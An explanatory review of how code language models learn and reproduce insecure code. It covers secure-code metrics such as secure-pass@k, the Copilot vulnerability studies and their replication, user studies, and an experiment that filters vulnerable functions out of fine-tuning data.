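# Training-Data Curation and Targeted Tuning as Ways to Reduce Insecure Code from Language Models

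## How insecure code enters a model, and how it is measured

Code language models are neural networks that write source code from a description or continue code that a programmer has begun. Their developers train them on large collections of existing software, much of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Those repositories contain security flaws, and models that learn from them produce similar flaws in new programs. Two remedies change the training. Data curation removes, repairs or replaces insecure examples before a model learns from them. Targeted tuning further trains an existing model, called the base model, with examples or objectives chosen to make its code more secure. Evaluations of either remedy need to test whether the code works as well as whether it is secure, because a model could avoid vulnerabilities by writing programs that do nothing.

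### Next-token training on public code

A language model treats a program as a sequence of tokens: words, brackets, runs of spaces and other short pieces of text. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole program $x$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these steps,

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. To write code, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. Training runs the same calculation over existing code and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the negative log-likelihood, which He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, give as the usual training loss:

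$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The training loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the token that the original programmer typed, and it has no term for security. Suppose 70 of 100 comparable functions in a corpus handle user input carelessly and 30 handle it safely. A model that fits this corpus perfectly will write the careless form in about 70% of its completions. A low temperature setting, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, can raise that share well above 70%.

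Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that a model like Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, generates code "as similar as possible to its training distribution", even when it could do something more helpful. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the same point about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on Codex, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, their study of how many of its completions were insecure. The model returns the most likely continuation of a prompt, which may not be the best by any measure, including security. Details of the prompt that don't affect its meaning can also change the quality of the completion.

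The Codex training set shows what ordinary data cleaning covers. Chen and colleagues gathered 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories and cut them to 159 GB by dropping files that looked auto-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. Because these filters check only the form of a file, they don't remove tidy files with security holes.

### A database query written two ways

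Many programs use the language SQL to work with databases, and SQL injection is among the best-known flaws in such programs. The Python code below looks up a user by a name that a visitor typed into a web page. It does this once by joining strings and once with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the value.

```python
# Joined strings
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'"
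cursor.execute(query)

# Parameterised query
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

If the visitor types `tom`, both versions return Tom's record. If the visitor types `tom' OR '1'='1`, the joined version sends this to the database:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the string early, and the database reads the rest of the input as part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the query returns every user. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on this flaw, explains that some database servers accept several statements separated by semicolons, which lets an attacker append a command that deletes the whole table.

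The parameterised version passes the SQL text and the value to the database library separately, so the value cannot change the command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that, given the same hostile input, the database looks for a user whose name is the entire string. The secure and insecure versions differ by only a few of the tokens a model generates, and the protection is easy to undo. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* warns that a programmer who puts quotation marks around the `%s` by hand makes the query vulnerable again.

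Ordinary tests tend to miss the difference. A unit test is a short program that runs a function and compares the result with the expected one. Both versions will pass a unit test that looks up `tom`. Looking up O'Reilly would break the joined query, because the apostrophe also closes the string, but someone has to think of testing that name.

### Where curation and tuning act

Model developers usually train in stages. Pretraining comes first and applies the next-token loss to a very large corpus of text and code. Fine-tuning is any further training of the resulting model on a smaller and more specific set. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning in which each example consists of an instruction $i$ and a desired output $o$, and the loss covers only the tokens of the output:

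$$L(i, o) = -\sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i).$$

A model can go through several training stages. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning a general language model on GitHub code, then trained it further on correctly implemented standalone functions to make a variant called Codex-S.

Developers can curate data before any of these stages. Cleaning a pretraining corpus targets insecure examples where they first enter, but the developer must then pretrain a model on the cleaned corpus to benefit. Cleaning a fine-tuning set takes far fewer resources but does not change what the model has already learned in pretraining.

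Targeted tuning starts from a model that has already learned to write insecure code and makes secure code more likely. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) chose the instruction-tuning stage in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* because it needs much less computation and far fewer examples than pretraining. Their method, SafeCoder, mixes security examples into the instruction data. He and Vechev's earlier method, SVEN, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to it.

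Ordinary training on a cleaned corpus only raises the probability of the code that remains. Targeted tuning can also lower the probability of particular insecure tokens, but only if someone has collected and labelled examples of them. It therefore also requires curation, though of a much smaller dataset.

### Naming weaknesses and searching for them

Both remedies need a definition of insecure code. Nearly all the research takes it from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue is a tree with four levels of detail: pillar, class, base and variant. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89, a base entry. The class above it, CWE-943, covers special elements in database queries generally, and the variant below it, CWE-564, covers SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java library.

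One piece of code can match several CWE entries. Pearce and colleagues describe a C program that reads the number of items in a shopping list from the user and reserves memory for that many without checking the number. This is both improper input validation (CWE-20) and excessive memory allocation (CWE-789), and a negative number also causes an integer error (CWE-190). Security tests often check only for the one weakness that a task is meant to provoke, so a program that passes may contain others. A match also does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code, a question Pearce and colleagues leave aside.

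To check thousands of programs, researchers mostly rely on static analysers, which look for flaws in source code without running it. Some match patterns. For example, rule *B608* in Bandit, a widely used Python analyser, looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from parts. It reports them with low confidence, or with medium confidence when the string goes straight into a call that executes it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, instead traces how data flows through a program. It reports SQL injection when a user-controlled value can reach a point where the database executes it. Both approaches are still in use. *SEEK* (2026), on secure code generation with retrieved security knowledge, uses CodeQL for one benchmark and pattern rules in Semgrep and Weggli for another.

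### Scoring security and function

The security rate is the share of generated programs that parse or compile in which the chosen check finds no target weakness. In the version He and Vechev introduced with SVEN, they sample 25 completions for each task, discard duplicates and programs that do not parse or compile, and run a CodeQL query written for the target weakness on the rest.

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, raised two objections to the security rate. The first is that removing duplicates can distort it. If a model produces the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once, the rate after removing duplicates is 50 per cent, although a developer would get secure code only once in ten attempts. The second, more serious objection is that the rate ignores whether the code works. A completion containing only comments counts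 as secure because it compiles and contains no weakness.

The standard measure of function is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all unit tests. Drawing exactly $k$ programs per task would give a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore generate a larger number $n$ and count the $c$ programs that pass. For each task, the probability that a random choice of $k$ programs out of the $n$ contains no passing one is

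$$q = \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The task's score is $1 - q$, and pass@k is the average of these scores over all tasks. For $k = 1$ the formula for a task's score reduces to $c/n$. Larger values of $k$ are much more lenient: in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 programs pass, which makes pass@1 equal to 0.25 while pass@10 already exceeds 0.9.

Fu and colleagues combined correctness and security in secure-pass@k, which uses the same formula except that $c$ counts only programs that pass both the unit tests and the security check. *CWEval* (2025) uses the same measure under the name func-sec@k.

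A small invented example shows why the combination matters. A model writes 100 different programs for one task, and all of them compile.

| | Pass the unit tests | Fail the unit tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness found | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Weakness found | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 100 programs, 70 are secure and 70 work, so the security rate and pass@1 are both 70 per cent. Only 40 programs are both secure and working, so secure-pass@1 is 40 per cent. The 30 secure programs that fail might contain only comments, and the 30 insecure programs that work might all build a query by joining strings. With the same two totals, the number of programs that are both secure and working could be anywhere from 40 to 70, so secure-pass@1 can't be worked out from the separate scores.

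When the two scores come from different tasks, even the lower limit of 40 no longer holds. This was long the usual practice, and Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) explain why in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. Most collections of security tasks had no unit tests, while general programming benchmarks such as HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, are mostly too simple for vulnerabilities to arise.

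Fu and colleagues also define a metric related to secure-pass@k, called secure@k<sub>pass</sub>, which estimates the probability that $k$ programs chosen from those that work include at least one secure program. In the table, secure@1<sub>pass</sub> is 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. The metric is useful for diagnosis, but a model that rarely produces working code can still score well on it.

Dai and colleagues think secure-pass@k is too strict because a program that fails a single unit test gets no credit, even if a developer could fix it in a minute. Their alternative, SAFE@k, gives an insecure program zero and a secure one a score of $(e^{p}-1)/(e-1)$, where $p$ is the share of unit tests it passes. It then averages the scores of the $k$ programs. A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38.

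Recent work has largely adopted secure-pass@k, which measures security and correctness together. *DeepGuard* (2026) uses it as the main score and still reports the older security rate, but warns that the older rate can favour trivial or incorrect code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) argues that researchers should optimise secure-pass@k because a gain in security is of little use to practitioners if it comes with a drastic loss of functionality.

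### When the analyser is wrong

All the security figures are affected by errors in the check used to produce them. A check can warn about code that has no flaw (a false positive) or miss a flaw (a false negative). MITRE describes how both errors arise for SQL injection. An analyser may warn needlessly because it fails to recognise that a program has already validated its input. It may also miss a call to a custom function or outside library that executes SQL indirectly.

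A user's report to the CodeQL developers on GitHub, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, illustrates the trade-off. Bandit flagged a query that the user's program built from variables, but CodeQL did not. A CodeQL respondent explained that building such a string is harmless in itself and becomes a vulnerability only if user data enters it and a database then executes it. CodeQL also seemed to have no description of how Pandas, a Python library for data analysis, passes queries to a database, so it could not trace the data that far. Bandit's rule needs no such description, but it also flags harmless code, such as a query built with a fixed table name.

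A training-data filter can miss insecure code or remove secure code, and the two errors do different damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are insecure, and an analyser catches 80 of those but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 secure ones. The filter removes 125 functions, more than a third of them secure. Of the 875 that remain, 20 are insecure, which lowers the insecure share from 10 per cent to about 2. The secure functions it removes are those that resemble a vulnerability, which for Bandit's rule means database code, so training includes fewer secure examples of a task where the model needs them.

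When an analyser checks generated code, false negatives raise the measured security rate and false positives lower it. Tuning can change these errors by changing the kind of code a model writes, so a comparison between a base model and its tuned version may be wrong about which is more secure, which would not happen if the errors stayed constant. Suppose the base model joins strings into a query and executes it through an ordinary database call, while the tuned model joins the same strings but executes the query through Pandas. An analyser that cannot follow data through Pandas would report a weakness only in the base model's code, and the security rate would rise after tuning even though the code was still vulnerable.

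When the same analyser filters the training data and scores the model's output, any flaw outside its rules stays in the data, reappears in the output and counts as secure in the final score. Dai and colleagues note that CodeQL's rules do not cover the whole CWE list and can be incomplete even for a single entry, and they measured how much it misses. A second analyser with different rules, or a test that attacks the running program, can expose some of these flaws.

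## The Copilot studies

When GitHub released Copilot as a preview in June 2021, it acknowledged on its website that the training code included insecure patterns and that the tool could reproduce them. OpenAI's report on Codex examined only one type of flaw, weak cryptographic settings, and called for a larger study. Pearce and colleagues carried one out that August and found that about 40 per cent of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. Later studies of Copilot start from this finding.

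### Eighty-nine unfinished programs

Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 scenarios, which are short programs with a gap for Copilot to fill. No scenario starts with the weakness it tests for, but a careless completion would add it. For example, one C program generates three random decimal numbers and ends with a comment prompting Copilot to convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number. The text can be 47 characters long, plus a terminating character, so the program could write past the end of the reserved memory (CWE-787).

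The scenarios vary along three axes. The weakness axis has 54 scenarios in C and Python, three for each of 18 entries in MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The study left out the other seven entries because they depend on a system's architecture, on code outside the file or on properties that CodeQL cannot check. The prompt axis has 17 versions of one SQL task. The domain axis has 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for describing hardware circuits, and covers six hardware weaknesses. He and Vechev later reused many of the scenarios to test SVEN.

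For each scenario, the researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions. A script repaired small errors such as missing brackets, and the researchers then discarded duplicates and programs that still did not compile. They used CodeQL to check the remaining programs only for the scenario's target weakness. Where CodeQL had no suitable query, as with all the Verilog, they read the code themselves.

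The researchers counted a program as vulnerable only if the flaw was definitely present. A completion that joined strings into a query but stopped before running it counted as safe, and so did one that relied on a function that did not exist. They did not test whether the programs worked, so if a prompt asked for code to delete a record and Copilot wrote code to update it, the mistake did not affect the result.

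| Scenarios | Number | Valid programs | Vulnerable programs | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness axis, C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50%) | 13 |
| Weakness axis, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38%) | 11 |
| Prompt axis, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) | 4 |
| Domain axis, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) | 7 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) | 35 |

The overall rate applies to tasks that the researchers chose because they invite a particular mistake, so it is not the share of all Copilot code that is vulnerable. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on HumanEval, the general programming benchmark, in which Bandit found weaknesses in only about 2 per cent of Copilot's programs.

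Copilot also gave each completion a confidence score and showed the highest-scoring one first. This ranking offered little protection, since the top suggestion was vulnerable in 39 per cent of scenarios, close to the rate for all completions. Pearce and colleagues note that novices may be especially likely to accept the top suggestion.

### Differences between languages and weaknesses

The gap between C and Python is hard to interpret because the two languages had different tasks. Most of the C scenarios concern memory errors, which Python programmers rarely have to think about. C usually did worse on the few weaknesses that appear in both languages. For improper input validation (CWE-20), 13 of 22 C programs were vulnerable, compared with 1 of 43 Python programs. Pearce and colleagues suggest that public C code may check incoming values less often. However, the C task concerned the value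 of a share sale and the Python tasks concerned web addresses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the language either.

Rates varied far more between weaknesses. The most common was null pointer dereference (CWE-476), in which a program uses a memory address without checking that it is valid. It appeared in 58 of 66 programs, often because Copilot reserved memory and then used it without checking that the reservation had succeeded. Operating system command injection (CWE-78) was next, in 55 of 66 programs. SQL injection appeared in 33 of 57, or 58 per cent. Only 12 of 63 programs allowed cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralising code hidden in it.

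Scenarios for the same weakness could also give very different results. Two of the tasks on hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) asked Copilot to check whether a user was a moderator. In one, 11 of 22 programs contained credentials written into the code. In the other, the prompt loaded the database credentials from environment variables, which is the recommended practice, and only 1 of 22 programs had the flaw. For password storage (CWE-522), Copilot often chose MD5, a hashing method that attackers can now break, or a single round of the stronger SHA-256, which was also inadequate by 2021. When the prompt imported bcrypt, a library for hashing passwords, 5 of 21 programs were vulnerable, compared with 18 of 20 and 17 of 20 in the other two password scenarios.

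The low rate for Verilog does not show that Copilot was safer there, because so many invalid programs were discarded that the rest are a selected sample. Copilot produced about 11 valid programs per scenario, against 20 on the weakness axis, and often used keywords from related languages or confused two basic data types. Pearce and colleagues attribute these errors mostly to the smaller amount of Verilog in the training data. Results for single scenarios ranged from no vulnerable programs to 12 out of 12.

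### Small changes to an SQL prompt

The prompt axis tested whether details around a task affect the security of the code. The control prompt, taken from a web application, was for a function to remove an email address from all subscriptions. Copilot's top suggestion used a parameterised query, but 6 of its 25 programs were open to SQL injection. Each of the other 16 prompts differed from the control by one change. The table gives the control and eight of the changes.

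| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 |
| Names the lead author of a popular Python library as author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce, the study's own lead author, as author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspells words in comments and function definitions | 13 of 23 |
| Rewords the comment that describes the task | 10 of 25 |
| Adds "in a secure manner" to the comment | 10 of 25 |
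| Adds the note "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Adds a safe database function above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| Adds a vulnerable database function above the gap | 17 of 18 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. With about 25 programs per prompt, a count of 6 vulnerable programs is not clearly different from 10, and Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. Still, there was no sign that asking for secure code helped. Some trivial edits also changed which program Copilot listed first. For example, replacing "remove" with "delete" in the comment made the top suggestion vulnerable.

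The effect of a neighbouring database function is much too large to be chance. Copilot wrote no vulnerable programs when the example above the gap was safe, but almost all its programs were vulnerable when the example was. The model had evidently learned both ways of building a query, and the surrounding code largely determined which one it used. A programmer adding to an old project that builds queries by joining strings would therefore probably get vulnerable code much more often than one starting from a well-written file.

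### The 2023 replication

In February 2023, after Copilot's preview, GitHub announced an AI-based filter for insecure suggestions, according to *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023). The filter targeted hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted directory. Because such a filter acts on code the model has already written, it can make a product safer without any change to the training data.

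Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the weakness axis with a newer version of Copilot. They used 29 scenarios covering 12 CWE entries. The new version returned an unpredictable number of completions, so they queried it repeatedly and collected up to 55 per scenario. They also removed duplicates more strictly than Pearce and colleagues, who had compared programs token by token. Majdinasab and colleagues compared the programs' structure and ignored names and comments. They checked most of the programs with CodeQL, and two of the researchers judged 141 by hand.

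| Weakness in Python code | Vulnerable, Pearce and colleagues | Vulnerable, Majdinasab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
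| Poorly protected passwords (CWE-522) | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 23 of 65 (35%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| All 12 entries | 219 of 571 (38%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

Majdinasab and colleagues give the earlier rate as 36.5 per cent, not 38. The difference comes from one scenario on hard-coded credentials, for which Pearce and colleagues recorded 11 vulnerable programs out of 21, but Majdinasab and colleagues' table lists 1 out of 22.

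Much of the fall from 38 to 27 per cent comes from scenarios in which both Copilot and the test for vulnerability had changed. Pearce and colleagues counted a program in a password scenario as vulnerable if it used a weak hash, but the replication's coders disregarded the strength of the hash. The replication also used different CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for a path traversal task that unpacks an archive, because the original study's custom queries no longer ran on the newer version of CodeQL. These cases make up seven of the 29 scenarios. In the other 22, 34 per cent of programs were vulnerable in the original study (149 of 438) and 35 per cent in the replication (109 of 312).

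Copilot may well have improved on the seven scenarios, since GitHub's filter targeted hard-coded credentials and path injection, but the two sets of counts aren't enough to distinguish any improvement from the effect of the change in the checks. Results were mixed for SQL injection, which the filter also targeted. In one scenario, vulnerable programs fell from 8 of 12 to none of 16, but in another, 19 of 27 programs were vulnerable. Unsafe data loading became more common, mostly because Copilot read YAML files with a function that is unsafe for untrusted input.

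### Copilot code in GitHub projects

Artificial scenarios cannot show how much insecure code ends up in real projects. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for code that developers had labelled as AI-generated, using phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". (This is a different team from Fu, Baker and colleagues, who defined secure-pass@k.) They kept a file if a comment credited the tool or if the project's description said that the tool had written the whole project. They excluded solutions to programming exercises, which left 733 files, 419 in Python and 314 in JavaScript. Copilot accounted for 672 of them, and two similar assistants, CodeWhisperer and Codeium, for the rest.

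The researchers ran CodeQL on every file, and also Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript. Unlike Pearce and colleagues, they searched for any weakness the tools could detect. They then read the warnings and removed false alarms and warnings about human-written code. The remaining warnings affected 200 files, or 27.3 per cent, including about 30 per cent of the Python files and 24 per cent of the JavaScript files. Majdinasab and colleagues cite a figure of about 36 per cent from an earlier version of the same study.

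The 200 files contained 628 weaknesses from 43 CWE entries. The most common, at 18 per cent, was the use of insufficiently random values (CWE-330). Code injection, cross-site scripting and command injection came next, while SQL injection made up 4 per cent. The findings vary widely in seriousness. Predictable random numbers are dangerous in a password generator but usually harmless in a game, and games were among the main sources of this warning. The list also includes dead code and conditions that are always true, which are often signs of careless programming.

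The rate of 27 per cent happens to match the replication's, but the two figures measure different things. Fu and colleagues counted whole files, with a median length of 74 lines, and a single bad line was enough for a file to count as insecure. The file with the most weaknesses had 22 in 1,595 lines. Their sample also depends on developers choosing to credit the tool, and it comes mostly from small projects with few followers. The study therefore describes code that developers had already accepted and may have edited.

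Fu and colleagues also asked Copilot Chat, GitHub's conversational assistant, to repair 295 of the weaknesses. A plain request to fix the code removed 19 per cent of them, and a request that included the analysers' warnings removed 56 per cent. No prompt removed any of the 15 command injection flaws. The study checked the repairs with the same analysers, so a rewrite that kept a flaw but no longer triggered a warning would have counted as a success.

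All these rates come from older tools. Pearce and colleagues tested the 2021 preview, Majdinasab and colleagues tested a version from 2023, and most of the code in the GitHub sample dates from 2022 and 2023. The rates are historical baselines, not estimates for the models that programmers use in 2026.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

Employers care whether people write less secure programs with an assistant than without one, which studies of generated code alone don't measure. Three user studies made this comparison and had different results.

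Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave short security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students. Of these, 33 could use a Codex-based assistant, and everyone could search the web. The assisted group wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed. When asked to sign a message cryptographically, for example, 3 per cent of the assisted group produced a secure solution, compared with 21 per cent of the others. On every task, the assisted group also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others did.

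The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across all tasks, after adjustment for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The control group had 14 members, so one person could shift its results by 7 percentage points. For SQL injection, the text reports vulnerable solutions from 36 per cent of the assisted group and 7 per cent of the control group, but the paper's table puts the control figure at 21 per cent, which would reduce the gap from 29 percentage points to 15.

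Sandoval and colleagues found little harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half the students received suggestions from an older Codex model. The researchers decided in advance that the assistant would be acceptable if it raised the number of severe bugs per line by no more than 10 per cent. The data supported that conclusion for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). Assisted students wrote more code, so they had slightly fewer severe bugs per line than the control group but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09). Within the assisted group, 63 per cent of the bugs came from code the students wrote themselves and 36 per cent from suggestions they accepted.

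Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people solve two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and scored each solution by the share of possible vulnerabilities it avoided. On the easier problem the median score was 82 out of 100 in both conditions. On the harder one it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. Neither comparison was statistically significant. Asare and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the three studies to differences in tools, languages and tasks. The results are consistent with that explanation, since the two studies that found no clear harm used longer problems in C, and the only task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear disadvantage was also in C. No study gave the same tasks to users of different tools, so the effect of the tool cannot be separated from the effect of the task.

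The user studies also cast some doubt on automatic checking. Sandoval and colleagues judged the students' code by hand because CodeQL produced too many false positives and false negatives. Asare and colleagues found that CodeQL missed every vulnerability in their test samples, although it worked on examples from its own repository. Pearce and colleagues had taken many scenarios from CodeQL's examples and documentation, where it is likely to be most reliable.

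### Tracing a flaw to the training data

These studies show that Copilot could write insecure code and that some of it reached real projects, but they do not show where the flaws came from. GitHub kept the training set closed and ran the model on its own servers, so outside researchers could not search the data for the source of a flaw or train a second model with that source removed. Pearce and colleagues only "theorize" that Copilot most often reproduces the bugs that are most visible in open-source code, and they add that their results do not measure the security of code on GitHub.

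Some of the results fit this explanation well. MD5 was once an accepted way to protect passwords, and unmaintained repositories still use it, which would explain why Copilot still suggested it. Copilot also tended to follow good practice when the prompt already did, for example by loading credentials from environment variables. In the cryptographic signing task, Perry and colleagues found that the assistant used libraries whose own documentation includes warnings that they are insecure, and they suspect a bias in the training corpus.

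However, a model can also write insecure code without copying an insecure example. Sandoval and colleagues point out that a line may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A call that writes text into memory is harmless unless an earlier line has released that memory, in which case it is a use-after-free error (CWE-416). A model could produce this flaw by putting safe lines in the wrong order, so removing vulnerable files from its training data might not prevent it. The prompt is another cause. In the SQL experiment, changing the prompt raised the vulnerable share from zero to 94 per cent, with the same training data.

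Comparing versions of Copilot also cannot isolate the effect of training data, since GitHub could change the model, its training data and the output filter between releases. A proper test changes the training data and keeps the model design, training procedure and prompts the same. Researchers must control the data to do this, as in a later experiment that filtered a set of 4.4 million Python functions.

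## Filtering 4.4 million Python functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran a kind of controlled test that was impossible with Copilot because its training data was closed. They fine-tuned the same open model twice, once on 4.4 million Python functions and once on the same collection without the functions that a static analyser had flagged. Both models then wrote code for the same 551,641 prompts. The analyser reported at least one problem in 5.85 per cent of the first model's functions and 2.16 per cent of the second's. Most of this improvement was unrelated to security, and reported security problems fell by a smaller proportion than reported problems overall.

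### Building the two training sets

The functions came from The Stack, a public dataset of openly licensed source code for training code models. Improta and colleagues downloaded about 24 million Python files and extracted every function with a docstring, the description programmers often put at the top of a function. This gave them about 73 million functions. They cut each docstring down to the sentences that describe what the function does, and dropped functions whose remaining description had fewer than ten words. They also dropped tests, empty placeholders and long functions, removed comments from the code and reformatted it in one style.

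After these steps, 5,516,412 functions remained. The researchers used 4,413,130 for training and 551,641 to monitor it, and kept the other 551,641 for the final test. In each example, the input is the description and the function's signature (its name and parameters), and the desired output is the complete function.

The researchers then checked the training set with Semgrep, using 686 rules. Of these, 582 concern security and 104 cover correctness, good practice, compatibility, maintainability and performance. Semgrep found at least one problem in 219,723 functions (4.98 per cent), which the paper calls low-quality, and syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84 per cent). Deleting both groups left a cleaned set of 4,156,154 functions.

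Most of the rules concern security, but just over half of the findings were lapses in good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. About 20 per cent of the low-quality functions had a security problem, or roughly 44,000 functions, 1 per cent of the training set. The most common was unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502), which made up 24 per cent of the security problems. The rest of the top five were SQL injection, operating system command injection, weak cryptography (CWE-327) and eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program runs text from an attacker as Python code.

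Figures like these depend heavily on the choice of rules. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues, which found problems in 39 to 97 per cent of the functions in three smaller datasets. That study used PyLint, an analyser that also checks style, and the most common problems it found were with indentation and long lines.

### Results for the two models

The base model was the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The company DeepSeek pretrained this family of models on 2 trillion tokens (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeek-Coder*). Improta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on the full set and one on the cleaned set, with the same settings and a single pass through the data. Each run took about 48 hours on three graphics cards. They also tested the base model without fine-tuning.

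| | Base model | Tuned on full set | Tuned on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one finding | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total findings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Functions identical to the original | 3% | 11% | 11% |

The difference between 5.85 and 2.16 per cent is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Across all prompts, the odds that Semgrep flagged a function were about 2.8 times as high for the model tuned on the full set. The paper overstates the effect by interpreting its reported odds ratio of 6.37 as six times higher odds of a low-quality function from that model. Because the comparison is paired, that ratio covers only the prompts on which Semgrep flagged one model's function and not the other's. Among those prompts, the flagged function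 came from the model tuned on the full set about six times as often.

Cleaning the training data did not measurably reduce the model's ability to write working code. The two models scored 0.51 and 0.50 on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference of one or two problems that is not statistically significant (p = 0.688). However, a benchmark this small could miss a loss of a few percentage points. The models also reproduced the original function exactly about equally often, but this is a strict test, since renaming a single variable is enough to fail it.

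Improta and colleagues measured a HumanEval score of 39 per cent for the base model, while Guo and colleagues report 65.2 per cent for the same model. The two teams may have presented the problems differently. If the higher figure is the better measure of the model's ability, fine-tuning did not improve that ability and may have reduced it. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two tuned models, but it weakens Improta and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning on clean code also makes a model more capable.

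### Security findings alone

The paper reports each category only as a percentage of a model's findings, so the security counts here are a calculation from its table. Security accounts for 6.87 per cent of the findings for the model tuned on the full set and 12.29 per cent for the model tuned on the cleaned set:

$$73{,}251 \times 0.0687 \approx 5{,}030 \qquad\qquad 22{,}466 \times 0.1229 \approx 2{,}760$$

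$$\frac{5{,}030 - 2{,}760}{5{,}030} \approx 45\%$$

Total findings fell by about 69 per cent, from 73,251 to 22,466. The same calculation gives these approximate counts for the other large categories.

| Category | Base model | Tuned on full set | Tuned on cleaned set | Change, full to cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
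| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |

The overall fall is a poor guide to how much safer the code became, because maintainability accounts for two thirds of it and security for less than 5 per cent. Many of the maintainability findings arose because the model tuned on the full set often left out the parentheses of a function call. In Python, `self.is_ready` refers to a function without running it, whereas `self.is_ready()` runs it and returns the result. Omitting the parentheses can cause a bug, but it rarely lets an attacker into a system.

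One function can have several findings, so the 5,030 security findings affect at most 0.9 per cent of the functions, and the 2,760 at most 0.5 per cent. The 0.9 per cent is close to the 1 per cent of training functions with a security problem, so the model tuned on the full set wrote insecure code about as often as the programmers it learned from. Both rates are much lower than the 38 per cent that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot's Python code, mainly because most of these prompts are everyday tasks with no obvious opportunity for a vulnerability.

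Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have done little for security. The base model produced about 5,150 security findings, almost the same as the model tuned on the full set, while tuning on cleaned data roughly halved the number. However, the base model also made syntax errors in more than twice as many functions. Among functions that parsed, the rate works out to about 11 security findings per 1,000 for the base model, 10 after tuning on the full set and 5 after tuning on the cleaned set.

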